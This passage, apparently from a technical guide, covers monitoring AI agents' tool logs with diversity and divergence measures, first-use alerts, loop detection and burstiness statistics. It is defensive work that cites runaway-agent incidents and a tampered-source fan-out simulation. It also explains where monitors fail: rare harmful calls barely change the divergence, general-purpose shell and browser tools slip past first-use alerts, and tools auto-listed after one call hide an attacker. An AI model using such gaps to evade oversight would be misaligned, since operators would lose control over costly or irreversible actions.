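| Baseline (P) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New log (Q) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
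| Average (M) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |

For this pair, the divergence is 2 − (1 + 1)/2 = 1 bit, which is the maximum. If a coin toss picks one of the two logs and a call is then drawn at random from it, the divergence is the average amount of information that the tool's name gives about which log was picked. The toss has two equally likely outcomes, so the name can't give more than 1 bit. It gives the full bit when the logs have no tools in common, and nothing when each tool has the same share of calls in both logs.

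The divergence is also closely related to Jost's comparison of pooled and within-agent breadth. When both logs are weighted equally, 2 raised to the power of the divergence equals the pooled effective number of order 1 divided by the within-log number. Here the ratio is 2, as expected for two completely different mixes.

A related measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new log from the baseline, is less suitable because it becomes infinite if the agent calls a tool that isn't in the baseline. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is always between 0 and 1 bit and is the same whichever log comes first.

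The next table compares several altered days with the support agent's ordinary one.

| Change to the support agent's day | Effective number, order 1 | Divergence from the ordinary day (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.54 | 0 |
| Article searches and refunds swapped | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| 200 extra searches | 2.33 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 extra searches | 1.27 | 0.21 |
| One call to a new money-transfer tool | 3.63 | 0.002 |

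The swap leaves the effective number unchanged but produces the largest divergence. A loop of 200 searches lowers the effective number by a third but hardly affects the divergence, because the agent was already searching a lot. An operator who can track both figures should therefore do so.

The divergence also needs a baseline. The policy and order sessions described earlier are both ordinary, yet they differ by 0.29 bits, about six times the effect of the 200-search loop. Comparing a session with others on the same type of task avoids this problem.

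Small samples also push the divergence up. Two logs of 20 calls, drawn at random from the same five-tool habits, will almost never match exactly. The approximation behind the Miller-Madow correction implies that each log's entropy is about 0.1 nats too low on average, while the entropy of the 40 pooled calls is about 0.05 nats too low. The two logs therefore diverge by about 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits, on average, so a divergence of that size between two such sessions is not evidence of a change in behaviour.

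The most direct way to set a limit is to calculate each baseline session's divergence from all the others combined and take a high percentile, such as the 95th. This limit accounts for noise from small samples as well as real variation, provided that new sessions have about as many calls as the baseline sessions.

A large divergence still doesn't show that the new tools are dangerous. Replacing one harmless look-up tool with another gives the same score as replacing it with a deletion tool. Even a change of name can produce the maximum of 1 bit, as would happen if two shell-only sessions from Bob's logs each used a different name for the shell. Anyone calculating the divergence should merge such names first.

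### Alerts for the first use of a tool

The last row of that table shows the main weakness of the divergence, which is that rare calls barely change it, however harmful they might be. A single transfer of money can matter more than anything else the agent did that day, but it adds only 0.002 bits. Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's API sample to be irreversible, which is too few to change the shares much.

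A separate alert for the first use of a tool fills this gap. The operator lists the tools that appear in the baseline for each task type and raises an alert when the agent calls any other tool. In the support example, the agent issues refunds every day for order problems but doesn't issue one in any of the policy sessions, so a refund during a policy question would trigger the alert.

The estimate of unseen tools from the previous section shows roughly how often this will happen. If 12 tools appear exactly once in a baseline of 10,000 calls, the chance that the next call goes to an unseen tool is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. An agent that makes 200 calls a day would then set off an alert about once every four days at first. The rate should fall as the list grows and rise again when the operator adds tools.

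The alert should therefore show how long the tool has been available. A first call to a tool the agent has had for six months is more surprising than a first call to one added yesterday, so it is a better reason to open the trace.

Alerts also need ranking by possible harm. NIST, the US standards agency, describes ways to classify agent tools that could help here, such as by whether a tool can have write permissions, how severe the possible harms are and whether its effects are reversible. An operator might only log the first use of a tool that reads public pages, but hold the first use of one that deletes records until a person approves it. Holding a call requires a check before the application runs it, because an alert based on past logs comes too late to stop the call.

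A person should also decide when to add a new tool to the list. If the software adds each tool automatically after one call, an attacker who controls the agent would set off only one alert per new tool, and every later call to that tool would look normal.

General-purpose tools are the main weakness of this method. If an agent already uses the shell every day, its first command to delete a folder doesn't count as the first use of a tool. To catch it, the list needs to contain individual commands, and the software has to check every program in a line, since most of Claude Code's shell calls run several. Browsers are harder still, because a click might open a page or confirm a payment. The names of general-purpose tools reveal the least about a call, yet these tools can often change something. In AISI's data, they grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers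 involved tools that can take actions.

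## Detecting narrowing and runaway loops

An agent is in a runaway loop when it keeps calling tools without advancing the task and nothing stops it. The effective number of tools falls in some runaway loops but stays the same or rises in others. Counting calls or repeated inputs often detects the problem earlier.

### How loops arise

A runaway loop can occur only if something keeps sending the agent back for another round and there is no firm limit on the number of rounds. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for this combination. Their program traced paths that lead back to the same model call, tool or agent, and checked whether a limit covered each path. It flagged 74 cases, and they confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

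Retries after a failure were the largest group, with 17 cases. For example, a project called LiteRAG prompts the model for a plan and then tries to parse it. If the plan is badly formatted, the program discards the error and prompts the model again, with no limit on attempts.

Repeated tool calls accounted for another 16. The program in a project called bisheng loops until the model replies without requesting a tool. That normally happens eventually, but nothing else stops the loop. The program also adds each web search to the conversation history, so each round sends the model more text and costs more. SC Media quotes an estimate by OWASP, which publishes lists of common software security risks, that the cost of a turn can rise from about $0.001 at the start to $0.50 by turn 100.

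Feedback between agents came third, with 14 cases. If a reviewing agent always asks for one more change and a writing agent always makes it, each message triggers the next one.

Loops can also start from polling, in which an agent repeatedly checks, perhaps every minute, whether a slow job is done. This is sensible while the job is running, but if the job crashes without reporting it, the agent can go on checking forever. An agent with a list of things to investigate may also never finish, because it can add new items faster than it completes old ones.

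Most software for building agents has a setting that limits the number of turns, but Hou and colleagues point out that developers leave it out, disable it or attach it to the wrong loop. For example, an inner agent may be limited to ten turns, while an outer program restarts it whenever a checker rejects its answer. Each restart allows ten more turns, so the limit never stops the outer loop.

The study found faults in code rather than loops in progress. Only 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed fault, but we can infer little from this about how often agents run away. A faulty program may never receive the input that triggers its fault, and the study deliberately excluded agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code. An agent with a limit of 1,000 rounds would pass even if it used all of them to repeat the same search.

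Some of these loops don't involve tools. LiteRAG's retries are calls to the model, so they wouldn't appear in a log of tool calls or change any breadth measure. To detect them, an operator also needs to count model calls.

### A real loop and a simulated one

The best-known recent case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour, with no attacker involved. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted ongoing business transactions.

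*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives a second-hand account of the cause. The agent was reconciling a financial company's ledger when it came across a corrupted empty value. It called a formatting tool to deal with the record, but the tool failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping. The agent could also write directly to the billing databases, so a loop could do more than waste money.

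That is more than 250 calls a minute, at about $3.33 each. Alarms based on spending are far too slow to catch this, because Amazon's cloud service logs a call within minutes but the cost appears in the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026). Even a five-minute delay would have let through 1,250 calls, worth about $4,200. Only a check that runs before each call could have kept the loss small. A limit of 200 calls would have stopped the agent in under a minute, at a cost of about $670.

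Whether a breadth alarm would have worked depends on what the agent repeated. If it called only the formatting tool, its effective number of tools would have fallen towards 1. If each attempt read the record, formatted it and wrote it back, the number would have settled at 3, which might be normal for that agent.

The security company Forcepoint has simulated a loop with a growing task list, which it calls agent-tool fan-out. SC Media describes a research agent that looks up a topic in a source an attacker has tampered with. The source returns a list of "related topics", and the agent's own instructions tell it to follow them up. If each call returned three new topics, the first call would lead to 3 more, then 9, 27, 81 and 243, for a total of 364 calls after six rounds. The seventh round would add 729.

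Without safeguards, Forcepoint's agent made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a limit on how far it could follow one topic to the next, and a "circuit breaker" that stops a run when tasks multiply, it made one call, costing $0.02. Forcepoint chose the 500-call cap and the price of $0.02 a call for the demonstration, and the look-up tool was simulated, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't show how a real agent would behave. Forcepoint has not seen a real attack of this kind.

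Runaway fan-out is hard to detect with breadth measures. If the research agent has only one look-up tool, its effective number of tools is 1 whether the run is healthy or runaway. Checking for repeated inputs doesn't help either, because every topic is new. The warning sign is a list of unfinished topics that keeps growing.

Nobody knows how often agents get into runaway loops in practice. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data-security vendor Cyera, reviewed more than 7,200 publicly reported incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. It verified 344 cases in which AI agents damaged a business, 188 of them without an outside attacker, and the outcomes included runaway API spending. These cases can't provide a rate because public reports leave out incidents that companies didn't disclose and sessions in which nothing went wrong.

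### How soon a breadth alarm goes off

Suppose an operator monitors the support agent's last 100 calls and sets an alarm to go off when the effective number of order 2 falls below 1.5. This value is normally 2.93. The agent then gets stuck and only searches articles.

After k looping searches, the window holds k of them and 100 − k ordinary calls. With a = k/100, article search has a share of a + 0.5(1 − a). The other four tools keep their usual proportions, so their squared shares add up to 0.09125(1 − a)². The alarm goes off when the Simpson concentration passes 1/1.5, or 0.667:

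(0.5 + 0.5a)² + 0.09125(1 − a)² > 0.667

At 61 looping calls the effective number is 1.51, and at 62 it is 1.49. The alarm therefore goes off after 62 calls, when article search has 81% of the window. (The small-sample correction makes it 63.)

How long that takes depends on the speed of the loop. The steady loops in the next table make one call every four seconds, the same pace as the seven-line support trace. The table compares the breadth alarm with a rate limit of 30 calls a minute, which is twice that pace, and with a rule that counts five calls to the same tool with the same input.

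| Loop | Rate limit | Order 2 below 1.5 | Five identical calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same search, 250 a minute | 7 seconds | 15 seconds | about 1 second |
| Same search, 15 a minute | never | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Reworded search, 15 a minute | never | 4 minutes | never |
| Same search and same order look-up in turn, 15 a minute | never | never | 32 seconds |
| Same search, 10 an hour | never | not reliably | 24 minutes |

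The rate limit works better than the breadth alarm on the fastest loop, and counting identical calls works better wherever the inputs repeat. The breadth alarm is the only one of the three that catches an agent that keeps rewording its search. It seems most useful for this, because a model that gets no helpful result will often try different words.

The effective number of tools doesn't detect the alternating loop. Two tools used equally give a value of 2, so it can't fall below 1.5 however long the loop lasts. A loop through three tools settles at 3, slightly above the agent's ordinary value.

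A loop on a rarely used tool can look like broadening at first. If the agent gets stuck issuing refunds, which normally make up 2.5% of its calls, the first two dozen extra refunds make the mix more even and raise the effective number from 2.93 to about 3.8. The number then falls, but the alarm goes off only after 81 attempted refunds, so an operator would want a much tighter limit on that tool alone.

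#### The slow loop

In the last row of the table, the agent makes 10 looping searches an hour alongside 8 normal calls, its usual rate of roughly 200 a day. Looping calls make up 10/18 of the window, so article search accounts for 78% of all calls and the effective number settles at about 1.6. It never falls to 1.5 as long as the normal calls keep their usual mix.

In practice the mix varies. If the normal calls are independent draws, about one window in five would contain enough ordinary searches to push the value below 1.5. The alarm might then go off hours into the loop and stop again, and an operator could easily dismiss it as noise. Raising the threshold to 1.7 would catch this loop more reliably, but it would miss a loop of five calls an hour, which settles at about 1.95.

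Separating the calls by session helps if the loop has its own session, because the effective number of tools for that session is 1. It doesn't help if a single long-running agent makes both the looping calls and the ordinary ones.

Counting identical inputs detects a loop however slowly it runs. The fifth identical search comes 24 minutes after the first, whatever else the agent does in between. The count needs only a keyed fingerprint of each input. But the rule needs an exception for polling, where identical calls are normal and a time limit works better than a count. If nearly all jobs finish within ten minutes, an agent still checking after half an hour probably has a problem.

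#### Ordinary work near the threshold

A threshold of 1.5 can flag normal work even for an agent whose ordinary value is 2.93, because that value is an average over different kinds of work. In the sessions used earlier to illustrate baselines, 80% of the calls in a policy question are article searches. Five policy questions in a row fill the 100-call window and give an effective number of 1.53. Replacing one ticket update with another search would bring it below 1.5.

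If policy questions and order problems are equally common and arrive at random, any five consecutive tasks will all be policy questions about once in 32 times. An alarm that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of task would give regular false warnings, which is one reason to compare each session with its own baseline instead of a fixed threshold. The result also depends on whether the window covers 100 calls or a period such as an hour or a day.

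### How far agents narrow in ordinary tasks

A loop is an extreme case of narrowing, but agents may also narrow their tool use during a task for good reasons. Aegis' *Tool Distribution Drift in 1,960 Tau-Bench Agent Trajectories* is the largest published test of a breadth alarm on real agent traces. Aegis makes software that monitors agents, so it has an interest in the result. The test used public traces from tau-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The agents ran on GPT-4o and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so newer agents may behave differently.

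For each trace with at least eight tool calls, Aegis calculated the Shannon entropy of the first four calls and subtracted that of the last four. Only 812 of the 1,960 traces were long enough. Entropy fell by at least 0.3 nats in 39.8% of them, and by at least 0.5 nats in 12.1%.

Aegis concludes that agents form two groups, those that keep using a varied mix of tools and those that "fall off a cliff", and that almost none decline gradually. Its evidence is a chart of entropy changes with peaks at zero and near 0.4 nats. But the method creates much of this pattern, because four calls can be divided among tools in only five ways.

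| Calls to each tool | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 0.562 |
| 2, 2 | 0.693 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.040 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.386 |

Subtracting one of these values from another gives only eight possible falls: 0.131, 0.347, 0.477, 0.562, 0.693, 0.824, 1.040 and 1.386. The only fall below 0.347 occurs when an agent goes from two calls to each of two tools to a three-to-one split. An agent that narrowed gradually over the whole task would still show either no change or a jump.

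The second peak has a similar explanation. The 27.7% of traces that fell by at least 0.3 but less than 0.5 nats must all have fallen by either 0.347 or 0.477. These values are on either side of 0.4, where Aegis reports the peak. The data may still contain two groups, but finding them would require longer windows, which have more possible values.

The 39.8% figure should also be compared with the rate expected by chance, since short windows vary. If each call were drawn independently from the support agent's usual mix of tools, the second of two four-call windows would have an entropy at least 0.3 nats lower about 30% of the time, and at least 0.5 nats lower about 9% of the time. The tau-bench agents used a different mix, so these percentages are only a guide, but they suggest that much of the measured narrowing could be noise. Counting how many traces broadened by the same amount would help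 settle this, because chance alone produces as many rises as falls.

The longer traces give better evidence of narrowing. The average fall was about zero in traces of eight calls and about 0.6 nats in those of 26 or more. Chance would give an average of zero at every length.

Tasks often require this kind of narrowing. A customer-service agent first uses several tools to find the customer and the order, then concentrates on the few that complete the request. Aegis makes this point itself. It doesn't claim that narrowing causes failure, and its data doesn't link the two.

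In the most extreme trace Aegis describes, an agent called four different tools and then looked up orders four times in a row. It calls this a single-tool loop. But the measure uses only tool names, so it can't distinguish an agent that read the same order four times from one that checked a customer's four orders.

On the shop tasks, 48.2% of the Claude traces narrowed by at least 0.3 nats, compared with 28.1% of the GPT-4o traces. On the airline tasks, the figures were 31.6% for Claude and 36.1% for GPT-4o, but only 61 GPT-4o traces were long enough to count, and a gap that small could easily be chance. An operator who switches models should probably expect the normal amount of narrowing to change, but shouldn't assume that one model always narrows more.

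### When the order of steps matters more

Breadth measures ignore the order of calls, which can determine whether the same few kinds of step are productive or wasteful. Deng studied 347 runs of DunCrew, an agent that works on a user's own computer, and classified each step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. Deng also compared the success rates of runs with different sequences of steps. Overall, 92.5% of the runs succeeded.

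| Three steps in a row | Runs containing it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Execute, execute, execute | 97 | 95.9% |
| Explore, explore, explore | 143 | 94.4% |
| Explore, execute, explore | 42 | 90.5% |
| Plan, explore, plan | 42 | 83.3% |

Three exploring steps in a row are as narrow as possible because they use only one kind of step, but runs that contained them did slightly better than average (the difference was not statistically significant). Runs with the plan-explore-plan sequence, which uses two kinds of step, did worst. Deng attributes this to the agent planning, looking something up, failing to use what it found and planning again.

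This is a plausible account of going in circles, but the evidence for it is weak. The low success rate is based on seven failures. It is significant at the 5% level, but there are up to 64 possible three-step sequences, and we would expect about three such results by chance from testing that many. An ordinary tool log also couldn't show the sequence, because planning steps aren't tool calls.

Deng then applied the same classes to 2,000 public traces from the coding agent SWE-agent. The longest stretch of exploring averaged 11.0 steps in failed attempts and 4.8 in successful ones. Part of this gap exists because failed attempts were nearly twice as long, but the longest stretch was also a larger share of the attempt, at 37% for failures and 30% for successes.

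Repeated editing differs more clearly between failed and successful attempts. Four edits in a row with no testing in between occurred 4.9 times per failed attempt and 0.8 times per successful one. After adjusting for the length of the attempts, this sequence was still about three times as frequent in the failures. A rule about repeated steps therefore needs testing on the agent it will monitor.

#### A trial of automatic warnings

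Deng also built a program, Governor, that monitors these sequences and adds a warning to the model's next instructions when a rule applies. One rule applies after 12 or more exploring steps in a row, and another after five steps of the same kind. The warning doesn't block anything, and the model can ignore it.

Success rose from 88.1% of 101 runs before Governor to 94.3% of 246 runs afterwards, and the model processed 44% less text on average. Deng did not randomly assign runs to the two conditions, and he acknowledges that the tasks or the user's habits may have changed in the meantime. The rise in success could also be due to chance, since its chi-squared statistic is only about 3.1, below the 3.84 threshold Governor uses to test whether its own rules work.

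Runs that received a warning succeeded 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for runs that didn't. This doesn't show that warnings help, because runs that failed within a few steps ended before any rule could apply.

Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. The rule about long exploration reportedly applied in 146 runs. Its threshold was always at least eight exploring steps in a row, so each of those runs must also have contained three in a row, but only 143 runs in the entire study did. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the trial is best read as a demonstration that such a system can run, not as a measure of its benefit.

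Two of the rules are still useful for setting an alarm. The rule for five steps of the same kind, which is the closest to a breadth alarm, applied in 14 runs, all of which succeeded. Either the warnings helped those runs recover or nothing was wrong with them. Deng switched off the other rule, which treated runs of 12 or more steps as suspicious, after finding that 97.4% of runs longer than 15 steps succeeded.

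### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate alarm produces mostly false warnings if real loops are rare. Suppose 5 of 10,000 sessions contain a runaway loop, and the alarm catches all 5 but also goes off in 1% of the other sessions. That gives 5 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so just under 5% of the alarms are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes nearly nine hours.

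| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 5 | 83% |

The 5% row shows the results of setting an alarm at the 5th percentile of the baseline. That setting may still be fine for choosing traces to review when there is time, but not for stopping agents automatically.

The number of real loops matters just as much. If 500 of the 10,000 sessions contained loops, 84% of the alerts from the alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct. Loops may be that common when agents attempt very hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues found repetitive cycles in more than a third of the failures they labelled. An operator should estimate the rate of loops from a random sample of sessions before deciding how strict to make the alarm.

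The false-alarm rate in this calculation is per session, not per window. In a session of 200 calls, a 100-call window moves 100 times, and each move can set off the alarm. A threshold that only 1% of windows cross may therefore be crossed at least once in far more than 1% of sessions.

Low false alarm rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 ordinary sessions with no false alarms. Few baselines are that large once the operator splits the sessions by task type and agent version.

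Requiring two signals to agree usually reduces false alarms better than making one threshold extreme. If each signal goes off in 1% of ordinary sessions and the two are independent, both will go off in only 0.01%. Signals are rarely independent, because a long and difficult session can trigger several at once. If one in ten of the ordinary sessions flagged by one signal is also flagged by the other, the combined rate is 0.1%, and a third of the alarms are real. The drawback is that a loop has to trigger both signals, so two signals that each catch 90% of loops would together catch only about 81% if their misses are independent.

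### Combining volume, repetition, concentration and progress

The rule below is a proposal based on the cases above, and nobody has tested it on agents. It uses four signals, with values that might suit the support agent's 20-call sessions:

- **Volume:** more than 30 calls in a minute or 100 in a session.
- **Repetition:** five calls to one tool with the same input and the same result.
- **Concentration:** an effective number of order 2 below the lowest 1% of baseline sessions for that type of task.
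- **No progress:** 15 calls in a row that return nothing new and change nothing.

Progress is the hardest to measure. Governor warns the model that it has explored "without progress", but the rule behind the warning only counts exploring steps. Software can compare a fingerprint of each result with those of earlier results. It first has to remove details that always change, such as the time, because they would make every fingerprint different. For an agent that works through a list, the operator should count the items finished and the items added.

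| Situation | Volume | Repetition | Concentration | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast retry of a failing call | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Slow identical search in a busy session | no | yes | not reliably | not reliably |
| Reworded search that finds the same articles | eventually | no | yes | yes |
| Two tools in turn, same inputs | eventually | yes | no | yes |
| Growing list of new topics | yes | no | no | only from the list |
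| Checking on a slow job | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Unusually simple policy question | no | no | yes | no |

No single column identifies every loop without also flagging ordinary work. A sensible rule is to let the volume limit act by itself, because it protects against losses whatever the cause. Below that limit, the agent should pause when a lack of progress coincides with repetition or concentration. Repetition alone should at least alert someone to the trace, because a busy agent that makes other successful calls in between may never go 15 calls in a row without progress. Concentration alone should only be logged.

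The slow job would trigger a pause under this rule, and polling tools therefore need the time limit described earlier instead.

The volume limit can't be very tight for agents whose number of calls varies a lot between sessions. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, the busiest 1% had at least 1,438 calls. A cap high enough to avoid affecting the other 99% would still have let the accounting agent spend about $4,800. For expensive or irreversible tools, a separate, much lower limit on each tool is safer, along with a spending budget.

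#### What to do when the alarm goes off

The response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm another call could do. When the evidence is weak, the software can flag the trace for a person without interrupting the agent. A stronger response is to send the model a message that describes the repetition and asks it to try something else or report that it is stuck. In Deng's system, such a message adds only 50 to 100 tokens, so a false alarm wastes few tokens. The model may ignore the message, so the software should check whether the behaviour changes within the next few calls.

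If the agent's behavior doesn't change, the software can hold calls that alter records or spend money while still letting the agent read. With the accounting agent, this would have let a person look at the corrupted record before the agent wrote to the database again. The last resort is to stop the run. Churchill argues that an agent should stop by default when it meets an error it can't resolve, and hand the problem to a person.

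A stop must apply to the whole run. If the software stops only a sub-agent, the lead agent can start another, and the loop continues with a fresh count. The operator also needs a list of half-finished actions, because an agent may have been stopped after charging a customer but before recording the payment.

Someone also has to receive the alarm. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher behind the fan-out simulation, writes in a blog post quoted by SC Media that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely examine how agents work. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports that Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for each API key, user and team. A runaway agent then uses up its own budget before it can affect the rest of the company, and the operator knows whose agent it is.

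## Reading the measures when activity comes in bursts

An agent may make hundreds of calls in one hour and hardly any in the next. A single busy hour can largely determine the day's effective number of tools but have little effect on an average of hourly values. To interpret a breadth figure, a reader therefore needs to know what time window it covers and how the calls were spread over that window.

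### Why agents work in bursts

Many agents run on a schedule. In an experiment on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a timer started each agent every 20 minutes to go through the same seven steps. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), each agent ran about 400 sessions in a week, fewer than the 504 expected from one session every 20 minutes.

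Batches and parallel work also produce bursts. An agent that receives a day's invoices at once may call the same reading tool hundreds of times in a row. A lead agent that starts ten sub-agents together can multiply the rate of calls by ten.

Between bursts, agents are often waiting for the user. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, the median tool call took 0.3 seconds, while the median wait for the user was 1.4 minutes and one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. These waits made up 92.3% of all session time, mainly because people left some sessions open for hours or days.

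*SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rhythm in two computer clusters that serve a commercial coding agent. The data cover two peak hours on 29 May 2026, when the agents themselves triggered most requests. About 90% of the reuse of stored text came within roughly 100 seconds of the last request that shared it, though a few cases came hours later. This is only a rough guide to one agent's pace, because unrelated sessions also share some text, such as an agent program's standing instructions.

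### One day with three different values

Suppose that for 23 hours an agent makes 20 calls an hour, four to each of five tools. In the 24th hour it makes 540 calls, all to one of the five. That tool ends the day with 632 of the 1,000 calls, and the others have 92 each. The Simpson concentration is 0.632² + 4 × 0.092² = 0.433, which gives an effective number of 2.3 at order 2.

| Calculation | Effective number, order 2 | What an operator can learn from it |
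|---|---|---|
| All calls pooled | 2.3 | How the day's total workload fell across the tools |
| Average of the 24 hourly values | 4.8 | How broad tool use was in a typical hour |
| Burst hour alone | 1 | Whether the agent narrowed to one tool at any point |

The pooled value suits someone who pays for the calls or runs the services behind them. It describes the agent's habits poorly, because the effective number was not near 2.3 in any hour of the day. The hourly average describes those habits better but nearly hides the burst, which lowers it only from 5 to 4.8. The lowest hourly value is the most useful for an alarm.

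Hourly values can mislead in the opposite direction. Another agent works steadily for 20 hours, using one tool at a time and moving to a new one every four hours. It might download files, then clean them, and so on through five stages. Its effective number is 1 in every hour and 5 for the day. An alarm for low hourly breadth would go off every hour, although the agent is following its schedule.

### Breadth within windows and between them

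The ecologists' split used earlier to compare sub-agents also separates these effects, with hours in place of agents:

pooled = within × between

On the burst day, 46% of the calls fall in hours with an entropy of 1.609 nats, and the rest fall in an hour with an entropy of zero. The average entropy, weighted by calls, is 0.740 nats, so the within-window number at order 1 is 2.1. Dividing the pooled number, 3.2, by 2.1 gives a between-window number of 1.5.

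| Day | Within | Between | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five tools equally, every hour | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| One tool an hour, changing every four hours | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 23 ordinary hours and one burst | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* interprets the between-sample number as how many samples of average diversity, with nothing in common, would together have the pooled diversity. The day of changing tools is therefore equivalent to five windows that share no tools.

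Dividing the pooled value by the hourly average works only if both use the same weights. The proofs in *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components* (Jost, 2007) calculate the pooled value from a weighted sum of each community's shares. Ordinary pooling weights each hour by its number of calls, whereas the simple average of 4.8 weights every hour equally. Dividing the pooled value of 2.3 by 4.8 would therefore give a between-window number of 0.48, which is below the minimum possible value of 1.

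If every hour gets equal weight throughout, the within-window number becomes 4.7 and the pooled number 4.98, so the burst has little effect. This weighting is better for describing how the agent spends its time, but weighting by calls is better for measuring workload.

Reports should also state the window length. If each window contained one call, the within-window number would always be 1 and all the breadth would appear to lie between windows. Short windows also introduce the small-sample bias. With five tools and 20 random calls per hour, this bias lowers each hourly entropy by about 0.1 nats but hardly affects the pooled entropy. An agent whose habits never change would therefore have a between-window number of about 1.1, so a value of that size is not evidence of change.

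### Choosing the window

The next table applies several windows to the burst day. The alarm goes off when the effective number of order 2 falls below 2. The agent makes a call every three minutes, except during the burst, when it makes one every 6.7 seconds.

| Window | Burst calls before the alarm | Delay | Alarm stops, after the burst ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock hour, checked at its end | 540 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
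| Last 60 minutes | about 31 | 3 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Last 100 calls | 62 | 7 minutes | 2 hours |
| Exponentially weighted shares | 47 | 5 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Session, after at least 40 calls | 40 | 4 minutes | when the session ends |

If the burst fills a fraction a of the 100-call window, the concentration is 0.2 + 0.8a², which passes 0.5 when a reaches about 0.61.

To compute exponentially weighted shares, the software multiplies every tool's share by 0.98 after each call, then adds 0.02 to the share of the tool that the agent just called. Older calls gradually lose weight instead of dropping out of a fixed window. The average age of the data and the random variation in the shares are about the same as with a 100-call window, but the alarm goes off 15 calls sooner because recent calls count for more. This method is therefore a good default for alarms on agents that run continuously.

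#### False alarms

A fixed time window is least reliable when the agent is quiet. If an agent chooses equally among five tools but makes only three calls in an hour, there is a 52% chance that at least two go to the same tool. The effective number of tools is then 1.8 or less, which sets off the alarm. Requiring a minimum number of calls prevents this but leaves the operator with no reading for quiet hours.

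A 100-call window always contains enough data, but the time it covers varies. On the burst day, it covers five hours at the ordinary rate of calls and 11 minutes during the burst. The window can therefore combine unrelated tasks, and an alarm may continue long after the behaviour that caused it has stopped.

Sessions keep tasks apart better, but many use few tools for good reason, such as the health checks in Bob's logs that used only the shell. Waiting until a session ends to check it is also risky, because a runaway session may never end on its own. Even in Zhu and colleagues' data, the longest 1% of sessions lasted at least 206 hours, more than eight days.

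Exponential weighting can cause false alarms at the start. If the software gives the first call a share of 1, the agent appears to use only one tool until it has made more calls. Starting from the shares in the agent's baseline avoids this, but makes it slower to detect a loop that begins right away.

A long window can also miss a burst altogether. *FineServe* (2026), a study of requests to language models, criticises earlier work for fitting one pattern of gaps to a 20-minute window, which overlooks clustering over shorter periods. It uses five-minute windows. Operators can likewise make the window no longer than the shortest burst they want to notice, provided it still contains enough calls.

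An operator cannot tell from any window whether the last hour of the example is a fault or a nightly invoice job. If the job runs every night, comparing it with its earlier runs is more useful than comparing it with the quieter hours before it.

### Measuring burstiness

The timing of calls within a window needs a measure of its own. Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and memory in complex systems*, proposed the burstiness parameter:

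B = (s − m) / (s + m)

Here m is the mean gap between calls and s is the standard deviation of the gaps. If all the gaps are equal, s is zero and B is −1. If calls arrive at random, independently of each other, s equals m and B is 0. B approaches 1 when a few gaps are far longer than the rest.

Consider a poller that makes one call every three minutes and a batch job that makes 20 calls, five seconds apart, at the start of each hour. Both make 20 calls an hour, with a mean gap of 180 seconds. The poller's gaps never vary, so its B is −1. In each hour, the batch job has 19 gaps of 5 seconds and one of 3,505 seconds, so

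s = √((19 × 5² + 3,505²)/20 − 180²) = 763 seconds

and B = (763 − 180)/(763 + 180) = 0.62. If both agents call the same tools in the same proportions, their breadth for the day is identical, and only B distinguishes them.

B does not depend on the order of the gaps, so Goh and Barabási added a memory coefficient, M, the correlation between each gap and the next. They rearranged the gaps of a random signal so that short ones followed short ones. The signal then looked bursty and M rose to 0.90, but B stayed the same.

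| Pattern of calls | B | M |
|---|---|---|
| One every three minutes | −1 | undefined |
| Random timing | 0 | 0 |
| 20 calls in a burst, once an hour | 0.62 | −0.05 |
| 23 ordinary hours, then 540 calls in an hour | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The last row is the burst day from the earlier example. Its mean gap and standard deviation are both about 86 seconds, so B is zero, as if the calls had come at random. An operator who monitored only B would therefore miss the most obvious burst in the table. M, however, is almost 1 because all the long gaps come before all the short ones.

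A more direct method is to group calls into trains, in which each call follows the previous one within a set time. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) lists the sizes of such trains among the standard measures. With a limit of one minute, the burst day has 460 trains of a single call and one train of 540. The analyst can then calculate the breadth of the 540-call train separately.

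#### Short records and simultaneous calls

B can't get close to 1 in a short record. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, showed that its maximum for n calls is

(√(n − 1) − 1) / (√(n − 1) + 1)

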